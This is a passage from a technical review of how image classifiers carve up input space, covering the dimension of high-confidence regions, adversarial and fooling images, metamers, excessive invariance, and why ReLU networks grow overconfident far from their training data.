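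They trained versions of ResNet-18 with different widths on CIFAR-10, both with the original labels and with 20% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. With some labels wrong, the score peaked sharply at about the width where a network can just fit its training data, and the regions at that width looked chaotic. With the original labels, the peak was smaller and came at a slightly narrower width. Much wider networks, including the standard ResNet-18, had regions with fewer pieces and smoother boundaries.

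A connected region can look disconnected in a slice. In the two-pixel square, the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) crosses the horseshoe-shaped region in two separate stretches, so anyone who saw only that line would count two components.

Fawzi and colleagues show a real case of this with two ImageNet photographs to which CaffeNet gives the same label. The path search found a slightly bent path between the photographs that stays in one region. The straight line between them crosses four other regions, so a slice along that line would wrongly suggest that the photographs are in separate pieces.

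Two points connected within a slice are also connected in the whole space, but points connected in the whole space may be disconnected within a slice. The score also counts the pieces of every label, so three correctly labelled images from different classes give a score of at least 3 even if no region is broken. Somepalli and colleagues prefer their score to a path search because it needs no optimisation and is easy to compute for many triplets. However, it measures how much the boundaries wind through a plane, not how many components the regions have in the whole space.

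Some of this winding comes from chance in training. Networks with widths near the peak had quite different regions when trained from different random starting weights, whereas much narrower or wider networks were more consistent. The wide networks fitted almost all the wrong labels with fewer fragments, so fitting wrong labels does not by itself require so many. Wrongly labelled images lay near the middle of their own fragments in the wide networks, but close to the boundary in networks near the peak.

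These results partly support Fan and Yezzi's view that capacity matters. Networks that can barely fit their training data do have more complicated boundaries. But the standard ResNet-18 has well over the capacity it needs to fit its training data, so this kind of shortage cannot explain its adversarial examples. The slices do not show whether the patch around a wrongly labelled image is a separate component. A path search starting from such images would be a better test.

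### Counting pieces and holes from samples

In *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018) adapted persistent homology, the method that Carlsson and colleagues used on small image patches, to the boundary between two classes. They link images that lie close together but have opposite labels, then link images with the same label if they share a neighbour with the opposite label. As in the work on patches, they record the pieces and loops at each permitted distance, but they scale the distance to the local spacing of the data so that one setting can work in both crowded and sparse areas.

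The method recovered all 25 loops in an artificial two-dimensional example whose boundary consisted of 25 circles of different sizes. Ramamurthy and colleagues then applied it to classifiers for every pair of classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, the totals for connected pieces ranged from 153 for 0 against 1 to 1,682 for 4 against 9. These totals add up the counts at every scale, so a total of 1,682 does not mean the boundary has 1,682 pieces.

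The MNIST totals are also not specific to the networks. Ramamurthy and colleagues calculated one set from the test images' true labels and another from the networks' predicted labels, and the published figures are identical for all 45 pairs of digits. The best classifiers were right on 99.61% of images on average, so the two sets of labels were nearly the same. The method uses labels only at the test images, so it mostly measures how the images of two classes are mixed together and cannot detect a bridge or a pocket in the space between the images.

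Their theoretical guarantee requires many more samples than this. Every part of the boundary must have a sample within a distance of about 17% of the boundary's reach. A pair of classes has only about 2,000 test images, too few to cover a surface with hundreds or thousands of dimensions that densely. *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which points to label. This helps when labels are expensive, but a trained network can label any array with little computation, so the harder problem is covering the space between the images.

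Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, also warn that such methods may need very large samples. They describe a study by Petri and Leitão that sampled many possible weights for a given architecture and compared the topology of the resulting boundaries. The study's method is close to what Ergen and Grillo proposed, but it relies on points sampled from an approximation of each boundary, so it has the same difficulty in high dimensions.

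For very small ReLU networks, a program can work out exactly how the pieces of the decision boundary fit together, because the network divides its input space into flat-sided cells and is linear in each one. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions of ReLU Neural Networks*, did this for 50 networks of each architecture, with random weights and two to four inputs. According to Ballester and colleagues, the topology of the boundary was remarkably consistent across networks with one hidden layer and varied more with two. The running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is not practical for a classifier with 3,072 inputs.

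## How large the regions are and what images they hold

A path between two images shows that they belong to the same region, but not how large the region is or what most of its images look like. Salvatore and colleagues studied both questions by collecting up to a million images from a label's high-confidence region and measuring how widely the images spread. They concluded that a network's region for "cat" has thousands of dimensions, whereas the set of cat photographs has about 20.

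### Sampling a region from noise

The sampling procedure resembles an adversarial attack that starts from static instead of a photograph:

1. Give every coordinate a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the log-probability of the chosen label fastest, and take a step that way.
3. Reset any coordinate below 0 to 0 and any coordinate above 1 to 1.
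4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label's probability exceeds 90%, then keep the image.

Salvatore and colleagues estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one direction is uncorrelated with variation along the others. It equals

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

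If the images vary equally along k directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is k. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. A direction with very little variance barely changes the ratio.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the collection. In a set of dimension d, the second distance divided by the first has a median of 2^(1/d). This median is 2 for points on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The method finds the d that best fits all the observed ratios. Like the neighbour-based method of Pope and colleagues, it underestimates high dimensions. Its estimates for networks were still rising at a million samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

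### Thousands of dimensions against about twenty

The table gives approximate results for three networks with ordinary training. The WideResNet-28-10 correctly labels 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

| Network and number of coordinates | Participation ratio, region | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, region | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
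|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms, 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. It has no fixed list of labels, so Salvatore and colleagues defined its region for a text as all images whose similarity score with that text is at least 0.6. As a control, they used the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its region had the same dimension as the regions for real descriptions, and samples from all of these regions looked like noise.

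One weakness of the CLIP comparison is that its threshold of 0.6 excludes nearly all real photographs of the thing described. Ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 with a simple matching caption, and white noise scores about 0.25. The experiment shows that CLIP gives very high scores to a wide variety of noise-like images, but these images do not form a larger set that contains the photographs.

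### What the participation ratio measures

These dimensions are participation ratios, which measure how evenly a collection spreads over different directions. They differ from topological dimension, which is 3,072 for every non-empty high-confidence region, whether the network is fragile or robust. Because a network's outputs vary continuously, such a region contains a small ball around each of its images, which extends in all 3,072 directions. The set of all arrays that people would call a cat also has the full topological dimension, since people do not notice a little noise.

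The participation ratio does not measure a region's volume. Shrinking a region to a tenth of its width in every direction leaves the ratio unchanged but divides the volume by 10^3,072. Salvatore and colleagues write that a region of 3,060 dimensions fills nearly all of image space, but the ten CIFAR-10 regions cannot all do so. The network cannot give two labels a probability above 90% for the same image, so the regions do not overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of image space.

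The sampling procedure also affects the result. With N samples in D dimensions, pure noise has a measured participation ratio of about DN/(D + N). For a million samples, that is 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the values for the WideResNet and the ResNet-50. The samples from ordinary networks resemble the starting noise in other ways too. Their variances cluster around 0.1, compared with 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction for the noise, and their patterns are as strong at fine scales as at coarse ones, as in white noise.

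The simplest explanation is that the samples are the starting noise with small changes. Salvatore and colleagues found that for regions with the highest dimensions, the distance from the starting point to the sample was close to zero. If nearly every noise image is close to the region, a procedure that starts at noise and stops when it reaches the region must return samples as varied as the noise. For ordinary networks, the dimension and the distance therefore measure the same fact. This fact matters because it means that a network's region for "cat" contains an enormous variety of images that no person would call a cat.

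### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to support their argument that such a region must lie close to every image. They place an ellipsoid with d dimensions at a random position in image space, which has D coordinates, and estimate its distance from a random point. If R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii, then

mean squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

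Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d directions, so each of these adds 1/6 to the squared distance between the point and the ellipsoid. In the remaining d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and the ellipsoid extends R towards it, which leaves a distance of about √(d/6) − R.

For 3,072 coordinates, the mean squared distance to an ellipsoid of very low dimension is about 512, the same as between two random points. Salvatore and colleagues write that this falls to about 50 for an ellipsoid of full dimension with radii between 6 and 30. With those radii, R is 19.3, and the formula gives only 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. Calculating the distance to the ellipsoid itself gives about 52.

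Squared distances of 11 and 52 correspond to distances of 3.3 and 7.2. Both are too far for a typical attack, since the usual limit for CIFAR-10 allows a move of at most 1.74. The ellipsoid is also too large to be a region of image space, because its volume is more than 10^250 times that of the whole cube.

A region with a high participation ratio can still be far from the starting noise. Suppose a classifier confidently labels an image "bright" only if its average brightness exceeds 0.9. Sampling this region from noise produces very bright noise with a participation ratio of about 3,070, but the mean squared distance from the starting noise is about 590, greater than that between two random images. In the toy model, distance can fall as dimension rises, but real regions need not behave this way.

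### Eighteen networks

The main evidence for a link with robustness is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions. For the most robust networks, the average participation ratio was about 250, still far above the value of 10 for photographs. The mean squared distance from noise to the region rose from almost zero to about 600 across these networks. Starting from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances but much the same ranking of networks.

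The appearance of the samples also changed. Salvatore and colleagues show samples from four of the networks:

| Robust accuracy | Recognisable samples | Participation ratio of those regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | – |
| 43.21% | None | – |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

In the network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog", and every sample looked like noise. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while its confident regions remain full of noise. On ImageNet, the regions' dimension again fell as robustness rose, and samples from the lowest-dimensional regions showed textures and parts of objects.

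Lower-dimensional regions still did not vary in the same way as photographs. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those in real images of the same class. The overlap was at chance level for ordinary networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones.

The fixed threshold of 90% makes the networks harder to compare. Robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence in test images they label correctly, while ordinary networks often have at least 95%. The threshold therefore selects fairly typical images for an ordinary network but exceptional ones for a robust network, and the search must go further to reach them. Doubling every logit would raise a confidence of 65% to about 97% if the other nine labels share the remainder equally. It would probably also raise the region's measured dimension, but robust accuracy would stay the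 same. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold according to its typical confidence in photographs.

An attacker can succeed without covering the measured distance, because a wrong label only needs to have the highest probability, even at low confidence. The network with 71.07% robust accuracy mislabels almost 29% of test images under attack, although the attacker can move each image by at most 1.74. By comparison, a squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24.

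The correlation between lower dimension and robustness may still be meaningful. The "bright" classifier shows that a distant region need not have a low participation ratio, so greater distance alone does not explain the drop in dimension among robust networks. However, adversarial training changes a network's confidence and gradients as well as the shape of its regions. To show that lower dimension causes robustness, researchers would have to lower the dimension another way and then attack the network.

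### Cutting regions with random subspaces

Two of the same researchers had earlier found the opposite correlation. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated the regions' dimension by cutting image space with random flat subspaces. In three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane almost always meet, but two random lines almost never do. More generally, two flat subspaces typically meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space.

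Each test started from a training image from another class and searched for the target label by moving only along combinations of d random directions. Repeating the test with different values of d gave d*, the value at which the search typically reached 50% probability for the target label. The estimated dimension of the region is 3,072 − d*. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the estimates for all ten labels were above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were typically enough to reach 50% probability.

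The method's estimate of a region's dimension also depends on the region's distance. Fort and colleagues explain that the method measures the region's projection onto a sphere around the starting image, or roughly how much of the view from that image the region takes up. A nearby region can fill more of the view than a distant one of the same size. Their search also has no limit on distance or pixel values. If a region were everything on one side of a flat surface, almost any line through the starting image would eventually reach it, and the method would estimate its dimension as 3,071 however far away the surface was.

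Fort and colleagues found that the regions' dimension rose with the width of the network and the number of training images, and fell when they shuffled the training labels. They also trained WideResNets of 11 widths from 15 random starts each, and those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 other kinds of image corruption, such as blur. In the later study, by contrast, networks with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

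The two results can both be right because they concern different kinds of robustness. Random corruption is much less demanding than an attack, and the WideResNets did not have adversarial training, so their robust accuracy was probably close to zero. The earlier result still shows that better or more robust networks don't always have lower-dimensional regions. But when Fort and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks, accuracy improved and the estimated dimension fell as they added more networks. An image has high average confidence only if most of the networks agree on it, and their regions seem to extend in different directions.

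The studies also disagree about photographs. Fort and colleagues report a participation ratio of 260 for a typical CIFAR-10 class, compared with about 10 in the later study. But they also report that 98 directions account for 90% of a class's variance, which would limit the participation ratio, as defined above, to at most 98/0.81, or 121. The figure of 260 must therefore come from a different definition or an error, and the later figure is more credible.

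### Different images with identical scores

Besides noise, the region for a class can contain images that show something else. Any network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 logits must give many different images the same logits. This is useful when the images differ only in ways that do not matter, such as the position of a dog in the frame. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2018) found that networks also ignore differences that change what an image shows.

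"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" (Jacobsen et al., 2019) describes a classifier in which every step is reversible. It turns an image into a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, then uses the first of these as logits, one per class, and ignores the rest when choosing a label. One can combine the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another and run the network backwards to get a new image. The new image looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first, so on ImageNet the classifier gave it the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 classes.

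The reversible network had an ImageNet error of 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a ResNet-152, which is not reversible, by adjusting one image until its logits nearly matched those of another.

These images overlap with adversarial examples. An image that looks like a dog but has the logits of a goose is an adversarial example if we start from the dog photograph, because the network's label has changed but the content has not. If we start from the goose, it is an example of excessive invariance, because the network still labels it a goose even though it now shows a dog. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that without a limit on the size of the change, both descriptions apply to the same image.

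They trace the problem to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. To test this, they added to each MNIST training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on such images, but its error rose to 73.8% when they removed the pixel, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit's shape. The reversible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7% when they trained it with an objective that discourages it from leaving information about the label in the unused numbers.

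### Straight lines to other classes

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a search that works on standard networks and records the route. It starts at a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high:

1. Find the difference between the current image and the target.
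2. Remove the part of that difference that lies along the gradient of the network's error. To a first approximation, moving along what remains does not change the confidence.
3. Take a step of 1% of the remaining difference.
4. Add a change of at most 0.002 per coordinate that raises the confidence, to correct for any loss.
5. Repeat up to 400 times, stopping if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value.

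The experiment started with about 1,000 ImageNet source images and altered each one to resemble five target images in turn. The final images usually looked almost identical to the targets, but the networks still gave them the source label. In most cases, confidence in that label also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image. The experiment also measured average confidence across triangles, each with a source image and two of its final images as corners.

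| Network | Typical difference from target, in levels out of 255 | Confidence, source image | Confidence, lines | Confidence, triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

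Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the regions as star-like, with straight limbs running from a source image towards images of every other class. The lower averages for triangles suggest that the space between two limbs often lies outside the high-confidence region. Confidence drops quickly just beyond the final image, so each limb ends near its target.

For the ordinary ResNet-50, a final image is the target photograph with a barely visible change, which makes it an adversarial example. The new finding is that confidence does not collapse along the line from this image to at least one photograph of the predicted class. When Balasubramanian and colleagues made adversarial examples with standard attacks, confidence fell almost to zero along such a line. Vrabel and colleagues found a similar drop and used it to detect attacks. An attacker might be able to evade such a detector by using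 the level-set search.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training makes networks ignore more, but the evidence is mixed. Average triangle confidence was much higher for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, but lower for the adversarially trained DeiT-S. The final images for adversarially trained networks were also further from their targets, sometimes with visible traces of the source, so the triangles did not reach as far. Stopping the search earlier on the ordinary ResNet-50, at a typical difference from the target of 13.3 levels rather than 4.8, raised triangle confidence from 0.61 to 0.70. The shorter reach therefore accounts for only a small part of the 0.83 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

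### Metamers

Two physically different stimuli are metamers if an observer cannot tell them apart. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a particular photograph. If the layer discards only information that people also discard, people should still recognise the object in the resulting image.

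About 20 people in each experiment sorted metamers into 16 categories. They usually recognised those from early layers, which closely resemble the original photograph. Recognition of metamers from late layers fell to nearly the chance rate of 1 in 16 for all ten standard vision networks in the first two experiments, even though the networks gave the metamers the same labels as the originals. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

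Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. However, a network's robustness poorly predicted how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 networks, the correlation between the two was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also found that one of two modified networks with similar robustness had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

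This complicates Salvatore and colleagues' account that networks become robust as their regions come to resemble human classes. The experiments measure different things, since a metamer must match a whole layer's activity and a sample only has to reach a confidence threshold. But Feather and colleagues asked people to identify the images in a controlled test, while Salvatore and colleagues judged their samples by eye.

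Most networks also failed to recognise other networks' metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network. People might also have individual peculiarities, but nobody can currently test this by constructing metamers for one person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, because changing a network's training or design can reduce them.

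*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but images could look natural when the optimisation switched between several networks every few steps. Using several networks rules out images that work for only one of them, which may also be why averaging predictions lowered the dimension in Fort and colleagues' experiments.

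As with Salvatore and colleagues' samples, the starting point and search method affect what a metamer looks like. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not sample all metamers evenly. Adding a penalty on rough textures made the images somewhat more recognisable. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for images that leave a network's response largely unchanged. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than metamers, even though the images were further from the original photograph. So a region can contain both noise and recognisable images, and no single search shows which are more common.

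### When robustness becomes a mistake

A network can also be too invariant to changes within an attacker's permitted range. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter the label people give an image but not the label a network gives it. They took MNIST digits and made each more like the closest training image of a different digit, after lining the two up with small rotations and shifts. They also made some changes by hand. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

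| Largest change per coordinate | Successful changes, automated | Successful changes, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested these images on a network that provably keeps the correct original label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per coordinate. On altered images within that limit, the network agreed with people 60% of the time for the automated changes and only 12% for those made by hand, because the guarantee forced it to keep labels that were no longer correct.

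No single limit on pixel changes avoids the problem, as the two-pixel square shows. The image (0.3, 0.7) is "unequal". Changing each pixel by 0.05 can make it (0.35, 0.65), which is "equal", while brightening both pixels by 0.3 makes it (0.6, 1.0), which is still "unequal". If a classifier labels the original image correctly and keeps that label under every change of up to 0.3 per pixel, it gets (0.35, 0.65) wrong. Robustness only to changes below 0.05 does not guarantee that it gets (0.6, 1.0) right.

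A better measure of distance would place each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label an image by its nearest labelled example. In their tests, more robust networks disagreed with people more often on the altered digits. Even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also found that training for robustness increased this vulnerability.

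For photographs, the usual limits on an attacker's changes are too small to create the same conflict. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of L2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of 22. A common limit for ImageNet, 4/255 per coordinate, allows an L2 change of at most about 6. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear on photographs once networks can withstand much larger changes.

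## Why networks are confident far from the data

Salvatore and colleagues needed the network's gradients to find noise that the network labels with confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had produced similar images with an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the network's confidence. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each label. At each step it copies one of these images at random, alters the copy and runs it through the network. The copy replaces the stored image for any label on which it scores higher.

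The evolved images looked like television static when each pixel could change independently, and had stripes, grids and other regular patterns when a small evolving formula computed each pixel's colour from its position. A network for MNIST digits reached a median confidence of 99.99% on both kinds within 200 generations. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59%, although for 45 labels it classified an image with at least 99% confidence. Its median confidence on the patterned images reached 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, about as high as on real photographs.

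Someone who knows the label can often see which features led to it. The image labeled "starfish" is orange on blue, and the one labeled "baseball" has red stitching on white. An image needs only the features that distinguish its label from the others, not the rest of the object. In many patterns, deleting some copies of a repeated element lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the network adds up such features regardless of how they fit together. Evolution was least successful at producing high-confidence images for dogs and cats. ImageNet has many labels for these, so an image that resembles one breed also raises the scores of similar breeds. The network was also trained on more images of dogs and cats, which may have made it harder to fool.

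Some of the images also fooled other networks. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the patterns evolved on GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Even when the predictions of three different networks were averaged, evolution found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 labels.

Retraining with a separate class for fooling images, an obvious remedy, failed on MNIST even after 15 rounds, when such images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned to the fooling class 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had evolved with the same kind of formula. It had learned to detect a style of image, whether or not the image showed an object.

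Newer networks have the same weakness, as Salvatore and colleagues' noise-like samples for ResNet-50 and the vision-language model CLIP show.

### A choice among listed labels

A softmax classifier cannot indicate that an image fits none of its labels. Its probabilities sum to 1 and depend only on the differences between logits. With two labels, logits of 2 and −3 give 99.3% confidence, and so do logits of −40 and −45, although the second pair seems more like evidence against both labels. With ten labels, confidence is always at least 10%, and it equals 10% only when all ten logits are equal.

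Ordinary training measures error only at the training images. Because the logits vary continuously, training also constrains them near those images, but it leaves them largely unconstrained in the rest of image space. For example, the straight-line classifier for two-pixel images was almost certain of its wrong label for (0.9, 0.1) because that point lay far from the boundary.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune attribute fooling images to their networks being discriminative models, which estimate the probability of each label given an image. On their account, such a model can assign a label to a much larger region of image space than the label's photographs occupy, and an image deep inside that region may get high confidence however strange it is. A generative model also estimates how probable the image itself is, so it could lower its confidence when the image is improbable.

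Even a perfect discriminative model can be extremely confident about strange inputs. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve around −1 for cats and around 1 for dogs, both with standard deviation 1. The exact odds in favour of "dog" at the value x are then e^(2x) to 1. At x = 10 they are about 485 million to 1, although dogs almost never produce such a value. These odds are correct if the animal must be a cat or a dog, but misleading if it could be a horse.

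The forced choice among labels explains only part of this confidence. CLIP can score an image against a single caption, with no competing labels, and still give noise a very high score.

### Following a ray to infinity

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence in its prediction approaches 100% as the input moves farther in almost any direction. The proof follows the ray of points tx, where x is an image and t runs from 0 to infinity.

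1. As long as no ReLU unit switches on (to a positive output) or off (to zero), every logit is an affine function of the image, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant.
2. Each pattern of on and off units applies in one polytope, a convex set with flat sides that may extend to infinity. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many polytopes.
3. A ray that leaves a convex set cannot come back to it, because the segment between any two points of the set stays inside. The ray therefore changes polytope only finitely many times, and it stays in the last one forever.
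4. In this last polytope, each logit equals its slope times t, plus a constant. If one label has the steepest slope, its lead over every other label eventually grows in proportion to t.
5. The softmax probability of that label is 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other labels). As every lead grows, the sum shrinks to 0 and the probability tends to 1.

Suppose there are two labels, and at distance t from the data the first label's logit exceeds the second's by 0.3t − 1. The first label's probability is then 1/(1 + e^(1 − 0.3t)), which is 0.27 at t = 0, 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.9997 at t = 30. A common way to make a network less confident is to divide all its logits by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the probability still reaches 0.9997, but at t = 270 instead of t = 30.

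The theorem covers networks whose logits are affine on each of finitely many polytopes. These include networks with leaky ReLU, convolutions, skip connections, and average or maximum pooling. The theorem assumes that no two labels have the same weight vector within a polytope. This assumption fails, for example, where all the units in a layer are off, because the logits are then constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for trained networks, and a failure would affect only rays that end up in such a polytope.

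The theorem holds for "almost any direction" because two labels can tie for the steepest slope along exceptional rays. For the bent two-pixel classifier, the ray of plain grey images is one of these. The logits on it are always 0 and −3, so confidence in "equal" stays at 95.3% however bright the image gets. Along every other ray, the probability of "unequal" tends to 1.

The theorem does not apply to many transformers, including vision transformers such as ViT-B/16, because they use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size for each input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that this keeps all later values bounded, including the logits. Bounded logits can still give very high confidence. The last layer of ViT-B/16 receives 768 normalised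 values, which form a vector of length about 28 before a learned rescaling. If the weights for two labels differ by a vector of length 1, one label's logit can exceed the other's by up to 28, and a difference of 8 is enough for 99.97% confidence in a two-way choice.

### Inside the pixel range

An image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, because every coordinate must stay between 0 and 1. If the largest coordinate of x is 0.8, x can be scaled by at most t = 1.25, where the label in the example has a probability of only 0.35. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, so it cannot by itself explain confident labels on noise within the pixel range.

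To test how far the construction applies in practice, they multiplied random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. They then set every coordinate above 1 to 1 to return the images to the cube, and the network still had over 95% confidence in 99.9% of them. At a factor of 8.1, this clipping affects about 88% of the coordinates, so a typical image is mostly white with dark or coloured specks. The theorem doesn't predict the network's confidence in these images, because a clipped image no longer lies on the ray.

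The same kind of network had an average confidence of 82.5% on smoothed noise without scaling. When an attacker could change each coordinate of the noise by up to 0.3, average confidence rose to 100.0%, and the altered images still looked like noise.

Inside the cube, a more likely explanation is that the logits are both steep and unconstrained. To separate photographs of cats and dogs, a network has to go from a much higher logit for one label to a much higher logit for the other within the cube. Ordinary training does little to keep the logits close together in parts of the cube without photographs, so large differences can develop there too.

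### Training on noise

The most direct remedy is to add noise images to the training data and train the network to give all labels equal probability on them. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with smoothed noise, made from random pixels or from training images with their pixels shuffled. In a stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), an attack first changes each noise image by up to 0.3 per coordinate to make the network as confident as possible. The network then learns to give all labels equal probability on the altered image.

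The table shows the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after an attack | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

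Simple training with noise lowered the network's confidence on noise, but hardly at all on adversarially altered noise. ACET lowered it on both without raising the error on CIFAR-10 photographs, which was 8.44% compared with 8.87% for the ordinary network. Neither method helped with photographs of classrooms or CIFAR-100 objects, which fall outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These look far more like the training photographs than noise does, so a network can learn to reject noise without learning to reject them.

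ACET does not prevent high confidence far from the data either, because the network is still a ReLU network. On CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. After the scaled noise images were clipped to the pixel range, the share with over 95% confidence fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on CIFAR-100, but was still 50.2% on SVHN.

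### Averaging over uncertain weights

An ordinary trained network has one value for each weight, although other values might fit the training data almost as well. A Bayesian network uses a probability distribution over weights and averages the resulting predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that doing this for only the last layer can be enough to reduce overconfidence. They used a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. It is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights, wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the fit and narrow where the fit quickly gets worse.

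For two labels, let m be the average lead of one label over the other and v the variance of that lead across the possible weights. The averaged probability is approximately

1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = m/√(1 + πv/8).

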